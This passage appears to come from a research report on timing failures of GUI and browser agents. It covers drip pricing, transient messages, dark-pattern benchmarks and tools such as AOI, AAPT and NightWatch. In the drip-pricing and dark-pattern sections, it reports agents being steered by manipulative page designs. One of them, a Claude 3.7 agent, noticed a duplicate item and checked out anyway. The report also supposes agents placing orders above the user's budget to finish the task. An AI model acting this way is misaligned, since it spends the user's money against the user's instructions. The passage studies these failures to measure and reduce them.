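Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xu describes a case in which an attacker used such a swap against a real user's agent. The Forbes page shows that accidental swaps can happen on a real site, but it doesn't show how many agents have clicked the wrong thing there.

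*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) found that 26.3% of the recorded agent software failures it examined began when the agent's tools gave it evidence that was outdated, did not exist or did not belong to the live target. This figure doesn't separate outdated evidence from the rest, and it covers programming faults rather than attacks. In one case, a tool always reported the same screen size, regardless of the real size.

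Google may have much better data. Chromium's code counts the results of its comparison for usage statistics, including how often a coordinate click was about to hit a different element from the one in the snapshot. Dividing that count by the total number of coordinate clicks would give a direct estimate of how often, in ordinary use, the page changes between an agent's look and its click.

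## Fees that appear late in a purchase

An agent can overspend even when no page changes between the time it reads the page and the time it clicks. Many shops use drip pricing, where they show a low price first and add compulsory charges later in the purchase. The agent may get an accurate snapshot of every page, including the one with the full price, and still place the order.

The receipt alone doesn't reveal this. Suppose a buyer told the agent to spend no more than $120 on a ticket, and the receipt says $131. Any of these could have happened:

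| What happened | Total in the last snapshot before the order | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total went up from $109 to $131 while the model was working | $109 | Looking again just before the click |
| The service fee loaded three seconds after the rest of the payment page | $109 | Waiting longer before the snapshot |
| The site added its fees page by page | $131 | Comparing the total with the budget |

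DynWeb's plane ticket is an example of the first row. A fresher snapshot or a longer wait doesn't help with drip pricing, because the agent already has the right price.

### A $100 ticket that costs $131

In the following drip pricing example, the agent's software takes a snapshot of each page after it finishes loading. The prices are invented.

| Page | What the snapshot shows |
| --- | --- |
| Seat list | Seat C4, $100 |
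| Seat details | Seat C4, $100, and a Continue button |
| Delivery | Ticket $100, mobile ticket fee $9 (the only option), subtotal $109 |
| Payment | Ticket $100, mobile ticket fee $9, service fee $22, total $131, and a Place Order button |

The agent should stop on the payment page, before it presses Place Order. It has no reason to stop sooner, since $109 is within the budget. The payment page doesn't change while the agent is on it, so the agent has time to compare two numbers.

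Stopping doesn't have to end the task. The agent now knows the fees and can go back for a cheaper seat. If the service fee is always 22% of the ticket price and the mobile ticket fee is always $9, a seat with list price p fits the budget when

p + 0.22p + 9 ≤ 120

so p can be at most $90.98. A $90 seat would cost $118.80 in total.

The agent doesn't have to remember the $100 price to stay within the budget, because the limit is in its instructions and the $131 is on the page. Memory matters more when the user sets no limit. If the user asked only for "a decent seat", the main warning sign is the 31% price increase since the seat list. By then, the software may have dropped the snapshot of that list from the model's history.

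Comparing sellers is harder. Suppose another site lists a similar seat at $115 with all fees included. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket would choose the $100 seat based on the listed prices and end up paying $16 more. To avoid this, it has to reach the payment page on the drip pricing site before it decides.

An agent might also read the total correctly, recognize that it is over budget, and place the order anyway because it prioritizes finishing the purchase. Asking the user to confirm would help only if the confirmation request shows the $131 from the payment page, not the $100 from the seat list.

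Some agents will never see the $131 total. On a long payment page, it may be below the part that a screenshot captures. An agent that groups its actions may also press Continue and Place Order without taking a snapshot in between.

### What late fees do to people

The best evidence on people comes from StubHub, a ticket resale website. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an experiment that StubHub ran on several million visitors in August 2015.

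Before the experiment, StubHub had included all fees in the prices on its seat lists for more than a year and a half. During the experiment, a random half of its US visitors still saw prices with all fees included. The other half saw prices without fees until the checkout page, where StubHub added about 15% plus any delivery charge. Sellers could not charge the two groups different prices, so the groups differed only in when they saw the fee.

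| | Effect of showing the fee late |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of buying at least once within the ten days | 14.1% higher |
| Amount spent by those who bought | 5.4% higher |
| Revenue per visitor | 20.6% higher |

If showing the fee late deterred nobody who would otherwise have bought, about one in eight buyers in that group (14.1 / 114.1) bought only because they saw the full price late.

Buyers who saw the fee late in the purchase also chose better seats and were more likely to end up in the first four rows. A percentage fee adds more to the price of an expensive seat than a cheap one, so leaving it out at first makes the expensive seat look like a better deal than it is.

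Many people did react to the fee. Of those who reached the final review page, only 18.5% of the late-fee group bought, compared with 33.4% of the other group. But the lower prices had brought far more people to that page. Late-fee visitors were 19% more likely to click on a ticket. For the totals to be consistent, they must also have been roughly 70% more likely to continue from the ticket's details to the review page. Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back from the checkout to choose again.

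Experience with the site reduced the effect only a little. Showing the fee late still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times before. After the experiment, StubHub switched everyone to late fees. Blake and colleagues found no difference in spending over the next three months between people who had already had ten days of late fees and people who were new to them, which suggests that the first group had not learned to expect the fees.

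An earlier StubHub experiment, in 2012, compared groups of soccer matches instead of groups of visitors. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for the 33 matches with up-front fees than for the 66 with late fees. With so few matches, this result is only borderline significant (p = 0.076), but it is consistent with the larger experiment.

A study of a large German cinema did not find the same effect on sales. According to Blake and colleagues, the cinema hid a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people started to buy, but more dropped out when they saw the full price, and the two effects canceled out. Showing fees late may increase sales more where buyers have many similar products to choose from, as on StubHub, than where most have already picked a film.

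The experiment can't show how many visitors went over budget, because StubHub didn't know their budgets. A person with a firm limit of $120 would probably do better than the average visitor. But watching the screen continuously is little protection against drip pricing. The visitors could look at the checkout page for as long as they liked, and many still paid more than they would have if they had seen the full price at the start.

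### Why people continue, and whether agents would

One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by comparing it with one seen earlier. A buyer who has spent five minutes thinking of C4 as a $100 seat may accept $131 as "$100 plus fees", but might have skipped the seat if the list had shown $131.

People are also reluctant to abandon something they have put effort into. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Realtime-Bench's) links drip pricing to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of time or money already spent, even though it can't be recovered either way.

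Blake and colleagues suggest loss aversion, since giving up the ticket at the checkout may feel like losing something. They also point out that going back takes effort, because the buyer has to search again and work out the fee for each new seat. Visitors who saw the fee late were twice as likely as the others to look at three or more listings, which suggests that some went through the checkout repeatedly to find out the full price. Someone who would need ten minutes to save $3 may be right to pay the $3, but that reasoning doesn't help a buyer who has only $120.

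Agents can make mistakes similar to those people make when fees appear late in a purchase, but the explanations for people's mistakes don't apply directly to agents. An agent doesn't get tired, has no ticket to lose, and can usually go back with a few more model calls.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes an agent choosing between two air fryers that both cost $882.90. It chose the one that the page said had been reduced from $1,669.99, and gave the reduction as its reason. This looks a lot like anchoring, though the agent may have taken the higher original price as a sign of quality. It is also a single example, and the misleading number was on the page when the agent chose, whereas in drip pricing the first number comes from an earlier page.

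There is better evidence that agents continue when they should stop. Tang and colleagues asked agents to buy one pack of paper towels from a site that added an extra item to the cart during checkout. An agent running on Claude 3.7 noted in its reasoning that the cart held a duplicate but checked out anyway. Its instructions allowed it to end the task if it got stuck or didn't want to continue. Tang and colleagues attribute such failures to agents giving priority to finishing the task. This behavior resembles a person's reluctance to abandon a purchase, but an agent could show it as easily on the first page as on the last.

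Researchers could show an agent the same $131 payment page after two steps in one purchase and after twelve in another, to see whether the effort already spent affects how often it stops. If it stopped less often after twelve steps, the likely cause would be something like the sunk cost fallacy or the longer history it had to keep track of.

### What tests of agents have measured

The agent tests closest to drip pricing come from research on dark patterns, which are page designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend. Besides the two studies above, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added dark patterns to 55 real shopping and booking sites. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) built TrickyArena, a set of four imitation sites.

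The table gives only the results closest to late fees. A higher figure means the design worked more often.

| Study | Closest design to a late fee | Worked on agents | Worked on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | Hidden information, such as an extra fee behind a link on the same page | 85% to 92% | 82% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Fees revealed at checkout, items added to the cart and preselected extras, counted together | 50% to 86% | 54.5% |
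| Tang and colleagues | An extra product added to the cart | 4 of 6 agents | 30% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | A warranty added to the cart, counted together with a "free" article that asks for a trial subscription | 0% to 74% | Not tested |

None of these tests isolates the timing of a compulsory fee. In Guo and colleagues' example, the link to the fee is on the page from the start, and the test checks whether anyone opens it. The test counts buyers as caught if they ignored the link, even if they would have read the total at the checkout. Cuvin and colleagues include fees that first appear at the checkout, but they give no separate figure for them.

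The other two studies used extras that the buyer could remove. An agent can complete a purchase within its budget by removing an unwanted warranty, but if a compulsory fee puts the total over budget, it has to choose something else or buy nothing. Cuvin and colleagues also required that every trick be avoidable and every task possible to complete, so their tests probably include few cases where the agent should buy nothing. An agent that does well on all four tests could therefore still pay $131 for the ticket.

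Overall, the dark patterns that Cuvin and colleagues generated worked on people 31% of the time and on the six main agents about 71% of the time on average, a difference of 40 percentage points. For the group that includes late fees, the difference was only 16 points, because people did worse there than on any other kind of design. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, did slightly better than people. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and agents on hidden information, though only 29 people took part, most of them young and well educated.

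People did better with the paper towels, where 70% avoided buying the extra item. About 11 people did each task on their own, so the true rate could be quite different. An extra pack in the cart is also easier to recognize as a mistake than a service fee, which people expect to see.

When people in that study supervised OpenAI's Operator agent, all of them avoided the extra item. This is weak evidence about human supervision, because Operator had avoided the item by itself and the participants were watching a recording.

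Some of the low figures for agents are misleading too. In TrickyArena, the agent with the 0% result completed only 31% of its tasks when the sites contained no dark patterns. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an agent that never gets through the checkout can't be tricked there. More capable agents got further and so had more chances to buy the warranty.

Cuvin and colleagues added a warning to the agents' instructions that described, among other things, charges revealed only at the end of a purchase. The warning helped mostly with countdown timers and claims about popularity, and less with other designs, including the group that includes late fees. None of the four studies tested a more specific instruction, such as "Do not place the order if the total is above $120", on a compulsory fee.

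All four studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well be better at comparing a total with a budget. But better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of one model family and found that dark patterns in general worked on the largest 74% of the time and on the smallest 39%. The smallest model also completed far fewer tasks, so part of the difference may again be that it didn't get as far.

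A proper test could copy the StubHub experiment. Agents would get the same seats, fees and $120 limit in every trial, but the fees would appear on the seat list in half of the trials and only on the payment page in the other half. The researchers would count orders above $120 and check whether the last snapshot contained the total and whether the model mentioned it. These checks would separate agents that never saw the total from agents that saw it and bought anyway.

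### What the law requires

StubHub's layout, which revealed fees late in a purchase, would now be illegal in the United States. A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took effect on 12 May 2025 and covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotels and holiday rentals. A business that shows any price for these must show the total, including all compulsory fees, more prominently than most other price information.

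Sellers can leave out taxes and other government charges, the cost of shipping physical goods, and optional extras, but must disclose them before the customer agrees to pay. Blake and colleagues mention that US airlines have had to include fees in their advertised prices since 2012.

The UK ban is broader, covering most consumer goods and services. Since 6 April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required the price a business states to consumers to include every unavoidable fee and tax. If the business can't calculate a charge in advance, it must explain how it will calculate it. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

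Under either law, the seat list in the example would have to show C4 at $131, since both fees are compulsory and neither is a tax or a shipping cost. An agent with a $120 budget would then reject the seat on the first page. It would still need to check the final total, because a US site could add tax at checkout and some sites will break the rules.

Neither law mentions software that buys on a person's behalf. The FTC rule requires that "ordinary consumers" can easily notice and understand the price, and the UK law refers to the "average consumer". An agent that opens the same page as a person benefits from these rules indirectly. It is less clear what the rules require if a site shows the full price on the screen but leaves the fees out of the text that the agent reads.

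Guo and colleagues think existing US and EU law is well suited to dealing with designs that hide information, but argue that regulation will have to change as agents do more browsing. Tang and colleagues want legal protections to cover people who act through an agent. They also want the law to specify who is responsible when a manipulative design misleads the agent.

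## Messages, animation and motion between snapshots

An agent can miss information that lasts only a few seconds or consists of movement, even if every snapshot is accurate. A late fee is easier to catch because it stays on the payment page until the buyer decides what to do about it.

Suppose a ticket costs $131, the buyer has $120, and the agent has a discount code. The agent types the code and presses Apply. Its software waits half a second and then captures the page, as Anthropic's sample code does. The other times in this example are invented.

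| Seconds after the click | On the page | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | The code is in its box and the total is $131 | Software captures a snapshot |
| 0.8 | A message slides in: "This code works on weekdays only" | Model is working on the snapshot |
| 2.8 | The message disappears | Still working |
| 4.5 | | Presses Apply again |

The software captures the page half a second after the second click, and the message again appears 0.3 seconds after the capture. A person would probably have read the message the first time, but the agent could keep clicking and missing it until it runs out of steps.

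Transient messages are notices that appear and disappear by themselves. Designers use the term "toasts" for small ones at the edge of the screen.

### What a still image loses

The agent misses the message, so it doesn't know why the total stayed the same. In a snapshot, a refused code looks just like a click that missed the button, so pressing the button again seems sensible.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AndroidReality's, gives a similar example. A page briefly showed a cache error message with an instruction to click Refresh. An agent that saw only the snapshots missed the message and kept clicking Login.

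A still image also loses direction and speed. A progress bar at 60% may be moving or stuck. Two snapshots are enough to work out its average speed, but they can mislead if the movement repeats. For example, a carousel that shows four offers for 2.5 seconds each takes 10 seconds to complete a turn. Snapshots exactly 5 seconds apart would show only two of the offers, however long the agent watched. Snapshots 7.5 seconds apart would show all four in reverse order, so the carousel would seem to turn backwards. An agent's snapshots are rarely this regular, so it would usually see the missing offers eventually.

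### The chance of catching a message

If a message lasts d seconds, the software takes a snapshot every T seconds, and the message appears at a random moment, the chance that a snapshot shows it is

d / T

as long as d is shorter than T. A 2-second message and snapshots every 5 seconds give 2 / 5, or 40%. If a task depends on three such messages at separate times, the agent sees all three only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). With snapshots every 10 seconds, the chance of seeing a single message falls to 20%.

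This calculation suits messages unrelated to the agent's actions, such as "Someone just bought the seat next to yours". A reply to the agent's click is different, because the click triggers both the message and the software's wait. If the message appears r seconds after the click, the software has to capture the page between r and r + d seconds after the click. In the discount example, any wait between 0.8 and 2.8 seconds would always catch the message, while a wait of half a second or six seconds would always miss it.

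Some agents can record the screen instead. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens? (2026)* describes a phone agent that can start a recording, stop it, and ask a model what happened. But the agent has to know that something worth recording is about to happen, and it usually doesn't when a message is unexpected.

### Motion that informs and motion that presses

Some motion carries information. A total may flash when it changes, and a password box may shake when the password is wrong. Other motion, such as a pulsing Buy button or a countdown to the end of an offer, is meant to hurry the buyer.

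Models can fail to understand what an animation conveys even when they are shown it. In *Beyond Screenshots*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 300 animations from websites, phone apps and desktop programs, with a median length of 3.59 seconds. They gave nine models ten frames per second and drew a box around the part that moved, so the models had far more help than a browser agent gets.

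Five of the nine models correctly named every basic kind of movement, such as rotating or fading. They did worse at identifying what the animations were for, and even the best model agreed with the experts' label only 64% of the time. On average, the models recognized 69% of the animations that gave feedback but only 24% of those meant to highlight something, a group that probably includes a flashing total.

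When a password box shook, five of the nine models scored zero for their explanation. Some reported no movement, and one described a collapsing progress bar that did not exist. In another clip, four models described the page around a small countdown bar but not the bar itself. Liang and colleagues also tried blending the last six frames into one picture, so that moving objects left a trail, but this alone did not help. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

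When a page uses motion to hurry a buyer, most of the pressure still reaches an agent that sees only snapshots. The agent can read the text "Offer ends in 02:59". It misses the pulsing of a button, which would draw a person's eye, but the button is probably still the biggest and brightest on the page.

Existing tests don't separate the effect of movement from the effect of the words. In their study of dark patterns, Tang and colleagues put a countdown timer on a product page, and a buyer could avoid it only by choosing a product without a timer. An agent could fall for that timer after reading a single frame, without seeing it count down.

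In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns worked on agents far more often than on people, including in tasks collected from real websites. Many of these designs don't move, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of motion. But it makes it unlikely that seeing only snapshots protects agents from manipulation in general.

A direct test would show agents three versions of the same product page, with a running timer, a frozen timer and no timer. If agents chose the product equally often with the running and frozen timers, but less often without one, the timer's text rather than its movement would be influencing them. The same test on people would show whether they respond more to the movement.

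### One hundred tasks that need watching or listening

Li and Shi built DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 browser tasks meant to be unsolvable from ordinary snapshots. The tasks are split evenly into ten groups. Four groups involve speech (podcasts, meetings, phone calls and interviews), four are silent (screen recordings, carousels, live dashboards and transient messages), and the other two are shared documents and games.

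They also built the Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), a layer of software between the page and an existing model. It adds three things to the usual loop:

1. It checks the screen about three times a second between snapshots. If at least 1% of the pixels have changed, it saves an extra image, called a keyframe, up to a limit of five per step.
2. It turns speech into text.
3. It has the model write a short note about what is new each time it chooses an action. The software later discards old images but keeps the notes.

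AOI also changes the format of the prompt, dividing the history into sections and adding a list of the page's elements. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 100:

| Model | Ordinary snapshots | With AOI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 45 |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 | 65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 55 |
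| Fara-7B | 17 | 34 |

The 82 is slightly flattering, since two more runs gave 78 and 76. All the gains are statistically significant except Gemini 3 Flash's.

AOI helped most models with transient messages. Claude went from completing 4 of these ten tasks to 9, GPT-5.4 from 2 to 8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 9. Fara-7B, the smallest model, fell from 4 to 3. Most models did worse on games because the extra processing slowed them down. Claude's score on games fell from 5 to 2.

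### How much of the gain came from seeing more

Li and Shi added the parts of AOI one at a time with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary snapshots | 38 |
| New prompt format added | 57 |
| Keyframes added | 58 |
| Speech as text added | 64 |
| Written notes added | 82 |

The prompt format accounts for 19 of the 44 extra tasks, although it gives the model no information about what happened between snapshots. Its most useful part was the list of page elements. AOI also improved Claude's score from 43 to 50 on a separate set of 50 tasks where nothing moves.

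Sound accounts for much of the rest. The four groups with speech gained 27 tasks in total, while the four silent groups (recordings, carousels, dashboards and transient messages) gained 15. Shared documents gained 5 and games lost 3.

Li and Shi call the notes "visual narration", but they helped mainly with tasks that involve listening. Adding them raised the scores for podcasts from 1 to 9, meetings from 4 to 10 and phone calls from 4 to 9, while carousels and transient messages stayed at 9. Apparently the model often failed to use speech transcripts unless it also had to write down what was new.

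Removing the keyframes from the complete system lowered Claude's score from 82 to 72. The three complete runs averaged 78.7, and measured against that average the loss is about 7 tasks. Seeing more between snapshots therefore seems to explain between a sixth and a quarter of the gain. When Su and colleagues reran AOI with a different model, without the element list or the audio tasks, it scored 37.4%, while the ordinary agent scored 39.5%.

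Li and Shi also made 12 tasks from real terminal recordings and texts read aloud by a computer, such as Aesop's fables. The ordinary agent and AOI each completed 11. The ordinary agent passed all nine tasks with speech even though it could not hear, so it must have guessed the answers or found them some other way. These 12 tasks are therefore no evidence that AOI's gains carry over to real recordings.

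### The carousel, and why notes mattered more than frame choice

In one carousel task, a page rotates through five customer reviews, and the agent has to count how many mention the word "excellent". A single snapshot can show at most one review.

At the first step, Claude noted that the second review did not contain the word, and at the next step it noted the same about the fifth. At the third step, it saw "Excellent customer service!" in the first review, and a keyframe taken while the slides were changing showed part of another. Claude correctly answered "2". Without notes, the agent might have discarded the image of an earlier review by the time it answered. But the published notes cover only three reviews in full and part of a fourth, so the agent may have been a little lucky.

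The software's method of choosing keyframes made almost no difference. Li and Shi tried one frame per second, three frames per second, frames in which many pixels had changed, random frames, and frames that another model classified as different in meaning. The agent completed 56 to 58 tasks with each method. This makes sense for messages that last a couple of seconds, because even one frame per second will capture them.

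To find out why the notes helped, Li and Shi had the model write them and then deleted them before the next step. Claude completed 74 tasks this way, compared with 64 without notes and 82 when it could keep them. More than half of the benefit therefore came from writing the notes, even if the model never read them again. Putting what it has just seen or heard into words before choosing an action may stop the model from overlooking the important part.

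The benefit of keeping the notes is less certain. Five of the eight extra tasks came from transient messages, where the score dropped from 9 to 4 when the notes were deleted. Li and Shi attribute that drop to chance. They also examined ten tasks that the agent completed only when it kept its notes, and found the key fact in the earlier notes for only two. Stored notes seem most likely to help with tasks like the carousel, where the facts appear at different steps.

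### Why extra images harmed Gemini 3 Flash

Gemini 3 Flash completed 57 tasks with AOI's prompt format, speech text and notes, but only 45 when it also received keyframes. To test whether the content of the keyframes was distracting the model, Li and Shi replaced them with random noise. On a set of 50 tasks, the model completed 24 with no keyframes, 18 with real ones and 17 with noise.

They conclude that the number of images is the problem. A model turns each image into many tokens, and the extra tokens may make it worse at working out where to click, an effect they call image-token dilution. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of six or seven tasks out of only 50 could be chance.

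The keyframes did most of their harm in tasks with speech, where the score fell from 35 to 26 out of 40. On dashboards and transient messages, Gemini 3 Flash did badly because of the new prompt format. It completed 11 of those 20 tasks with ordinary snapshots, but only 2 with the new format and no keyframes. Installing AOI would therefore have made this model worse at catching toasts.

### Events placed between the captures

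Liu and colleagues designed DynamicGUIBench so that something important happens between two snapshots. It has 149 tasks in ten desktop applications, 38 of them in Chrome, and four kinds of problem:

- A warning or error interrupts the task.
- The agent needs something that was on the screen only briefly, such as a recent selection.
- A list changes, and the agent has to choose by price or date instead of position.
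- Something in a text, image or video tells the agent when to act.

The best ordinary agent, running on the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%. Missed events can't explain all of these failures, because the same Qwen model completed only 25.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, where the screen mostly stays still. None of the agents tested used a leading model from 2026.

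The researchers' system, DynamicUI, records a video of the screen and groups similar frames. It writes a caption for one frame from each group and passes along those that seem relevant to the task. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then comments on the agent's progress. The system raised the success rate to 22.1% when Qwen3-VL-8B chose the actions.

Most of that gain came from the second model. Selecting frames from the video raised success from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of about three tasks, and adding the comments raised it to 20.8%. A final step that corrects the agent's record of its actions raised it to 22.1%. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the comments itself, success fell to 11.3%, below the ordinary agent's score.

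Liu and colleagues seem to contradict Li and Shi by arguing that choosing the right frames matters. They compare their 22.1% with 16.8% for one evenly spaced frame and 16.4% for three. But the 22.1% includes the help from GPT-5.4-mini. If the evenly spaced frames did not get that help, their scores should be compared with 17.4%, a difference of about one task.

### Deciding how long to watch

Most agent tests rely on static screenshots and leave out sound and timing, according to *OmniGUI* (2026). An agent that could record video would also have to decide when and for how long. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms*, tested this on a browser-based copy of a short-video app.

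The LivingScreen benchmark has 499 tasks and 1,528 videos. In some tasks, the agent only has to like a video or jump to a certain moment. In others, it has to compare several videos or find and report the ones that break a rule. The agent can take a screenshot, record the screen for a chosen time at a chosen frame rate, or wait.

| | Tasks completed | Share of video time watched |
| --- | --- | --- |
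| People | 94.0% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.3% | 11.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 65.6% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.8% | 14.4% |

Claude and GPT received recordings as sets of images, while the other two models could take video directly. The human participants were annotators who co-authored the paper, so ordinary users might score lower.

In the tasks that required understanding the videos, people watched only a tenth or less of each video 52% of the time. Each of the four best models did this at most 26% of the time. An annotator checked 100 runs from each of these models and found that in 39% to 61% of runs, depending on the model, the agent had watched too little of a video that mattered. In 25% to 43%, it had spent too long on a video that was irrelevant or that it already understood. Some runs had both problems.

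Telling the agent how to watch did not help. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 65.6% of tasks with its normal instructions, 56.3% when told to watch less and 57.1% when told to watch more. It completed 59.4% when told to copy the human method of taking a quick look first and a longer one if needed.

These videos are easier for an agent than a toast, because it can replay anything it misses. A browser agent that recorded the ticket page would have only one chance to choose the right few seconds.

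### Preparing the answer before the message appears

Even an agent that sees a message may reply too late. Dong and colleagues addressed this with Adaptive Anticipatory Policy Trees (AAPT), a method in which the model decides in advance what to do about each message that might appear.

They tested it on their disappearing three-key prompt. The agent knew which keys were possible but not which one the prompt would ask for. AAPT worked as follows:

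1. While the screen was still, the model wrote a short list of rules, such as "If the prompt asks for Enter, press Enter".
2. Software watched the screen at 30 frames per second for a change.
3. When the prompt appeared, the same model chose the matching rule in a very short reply.
4. The software checked that the rule was still within its time limit and pressed the key.

When the prompt stayed on screen for 650 milliseconds, the ordinary agent succeeded in 21 of 42 trials (0.50) and AAPT in 33 (0.79). Neither pressed a wrong key. An agent that predicted two steps ahead but still wrote out its action after the prompt appeared never succeeded. AAPT's advantage therefore comes from doing most of the writing before the prompt appears, not from prediction alone.

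The ordinary agent in this test was unusually fast. It ran on an open-weight model on the researchers' own hardware and typically replied in 567 milliseconds, about a seventh of the average gap that Xu measured on a simple checkout page. AAPT might not help a slower model, because the model must still reply quickly to choose the rule. Two slower models of similar size failed the speed requirement, and AAPT succeeded in none of their trials.

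AAPT also needs a quiet period to prepare. With half a second or one second, it failed all 42 trials. With two seconds it did about as well as the ordinary agent, and with four seconds it succeeded every time. It generated 3.2 times as much text per trial.

The possible messages have to be known in advance. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, AAPT completed 6 and the ordinary agent 7. AAPT won four dashboard tasks where the right response was predictable. It did worse on transient messages and forms, completing 2 of 10 tasks while the ordinary agent completed 4. For the ticket, an agent could prepare the rule "If the total goes above $120, stop", but it could hardly prepare for an unfamiliar message about weekday codes.

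A badly written list of rules can also be dangerous. In a version with five possible keys, AAPT pressed no wrong keys when the model could write five rules. When the model could write seven, it often filled the extra places with a rule that assigned a default key to any "unknown prompt". AAPT then pressed the wrong key in 15 of 42 trials. On a payment page, the default action for unknown messages should be to stop.

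### Which messages outlast an agent's reply

Reading a message takes one snapshot. Clicking something in it, such as an Undo button, requires the message to stay on the screen until the click lands. With an observation-to-action gap of Δ seconds, the software has to capture the message while it still has more than Δ seconds left. The chance of that is

(d − Δ) / T

or zero if the message lasts no longer than the gap, and 100% if the formula gives more than 1. The agent in Chen and Wang's Disappearing Notification test failed in this way.

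The times in the table come from Dong and colleagues' list of 19 real time limits. The percentages assume random timing, snapshots every 5 seconds, and a gap of 4.06 seconds, which is Xu's average for the checkout page.

| Message | Time on screen | Chance of seeing it | Chance of clicking it in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android toast, short | 2 seconds | 40% | 0% |
| Android toast, long | 3.5 seconds | 70% | 0% |
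| Default message in apps built with Flutter | 4 seconds | 80% | 0% |
| Default toast in Bootstrap, a toolkit for websites | 5 seconds | 100% | 19% |
| Windows 11 notification | 5 seconds | 100% | 19% |
| iPhone notification | 5 to 7 seconds | 100% | 19% to 59% |
| Request to approve a login in the Duo app | 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |

An agent with these timings would see most messages but could rarely click one before it disappeared. With Xu's longer average gap of 6.51 seconds, it would be too late to click any message in the table except the login request and the longest iPhone notifications. Most toasts only need reading, though, so the chance of seeing them matters more.

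Developers can change many of these times. Google's design guidelines for Android suggest showing brief messages at the bottom of the screen for 4 to 10 seconds. An agent with a 4-second gap between snapshots could read and click a message that stays up for 10 seconds.

Five of the 19 time limits are half a second or less, such as the time allowed between the two clicks of a double-click. Software can send a double-click as one command, so the model's speed doesn't affect it. Another five are at least 10 seconds. One of these comes from the international accessibility guidelines for websites, which give users at least 20 seconds to respond to a warning that their session is about to end. The rule exists for people who need more time to read or react, but 20 seconds is also enough for most agents.

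## Ways to narrow the gap, and what they cost

Website owners could leave their messages on the screen for longer, but an agent's developer can't make them. The developer can have software watch the page between snapshots, check the page just before acting, or use a faster model. Browser makers could let an agent hold part of a page still for a moment. Spending limits and requests for the user's approval control the purchase rather than the page.

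Each remedy repairs only some of the failures:

| Remedy | Page still loading | Target moved or replaced | Price changed before the click | Message came and went | Fee added late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch between snapshots | Yes | If the model can start again in time | If the software notices | Yes, for reading | No |
| Check just before acting | No | Yes | If the check covers the price | No | No |
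| Respond faster | No | Happens less often | Happens less often | Happens less often | No |
| Hold the page still | No | Yes | On the page, but not on the site's server | No | No |
| Limit the charge | No | Only if the wrong item costs too much | Yes, above the limit | No | Yes, above the limit |
| Ask the user | No | If the user sees the current page | If the user sees the current price | No | If the request shows the full total |

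### How NightWatch works

NightWatch, which Su and colleagues published in November 2026, monitors the page and also checks it before the agent acts. The agent's usual large model still makes every decision about the task. A much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), estimates from the screen whether the agent's snapshot is still valid.

1. Software captures the screen ten times a second. It ignores tiny changes such as a blinking cursor, and calls the small model when at least 0.04% of the picture has changed.
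2. The small model receives the agent's last snapshot, the current screen and close-ups of the relevant areas. It estimates the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared. There are 16 questions, and none of them mentions a particular website or program.
3. Ordinary code compares these estimates with fixed thresholds and decides whether to step in.

The code can step in at three points:

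- **Interrupt.** The large model is still working, and the small model puts the chance of a new dialog, an error or a different page at 50% or more. The code cancels the large model's work and starts the step again from the current screen. Advertisements and other harmless movement don't count.
- **Void.** The action is ready, but the small model is at least 80% sure that its target has gone, changed or been covered, or that a new dialog has appeared. The code cancels the action, and the large model decides again.
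- **Wake.** The action is done, and the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds. If the small model is 99% sure that the page is ready, the code takes the next snapshot. It waits at most 10 seconds.

In a whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the middle hole and took almost five seconds to produce a click. The mole had moved by then, so NightWatch canceled the click and took a new snapshot. The agent then hit the mole in its new place. The agent won this game in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it.

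Su and colleagues used recordings to train the small model to recognize a finished page, because recordings show what happened next. They counted a screen as settled if nothing significant changed in the following second. The flight search page showed only gray bars and nothing on it moved for 2.4 seconds, so by that rule alone it would count as finished for over a second of that time. NightWatch has a separate question about spinners and placeholders, which should catch such pages.

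### Time saved and tasks completed

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and ran each task three times. The agent used MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large model from Xiaomi.

| | Plain agent | With NightWatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps with a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
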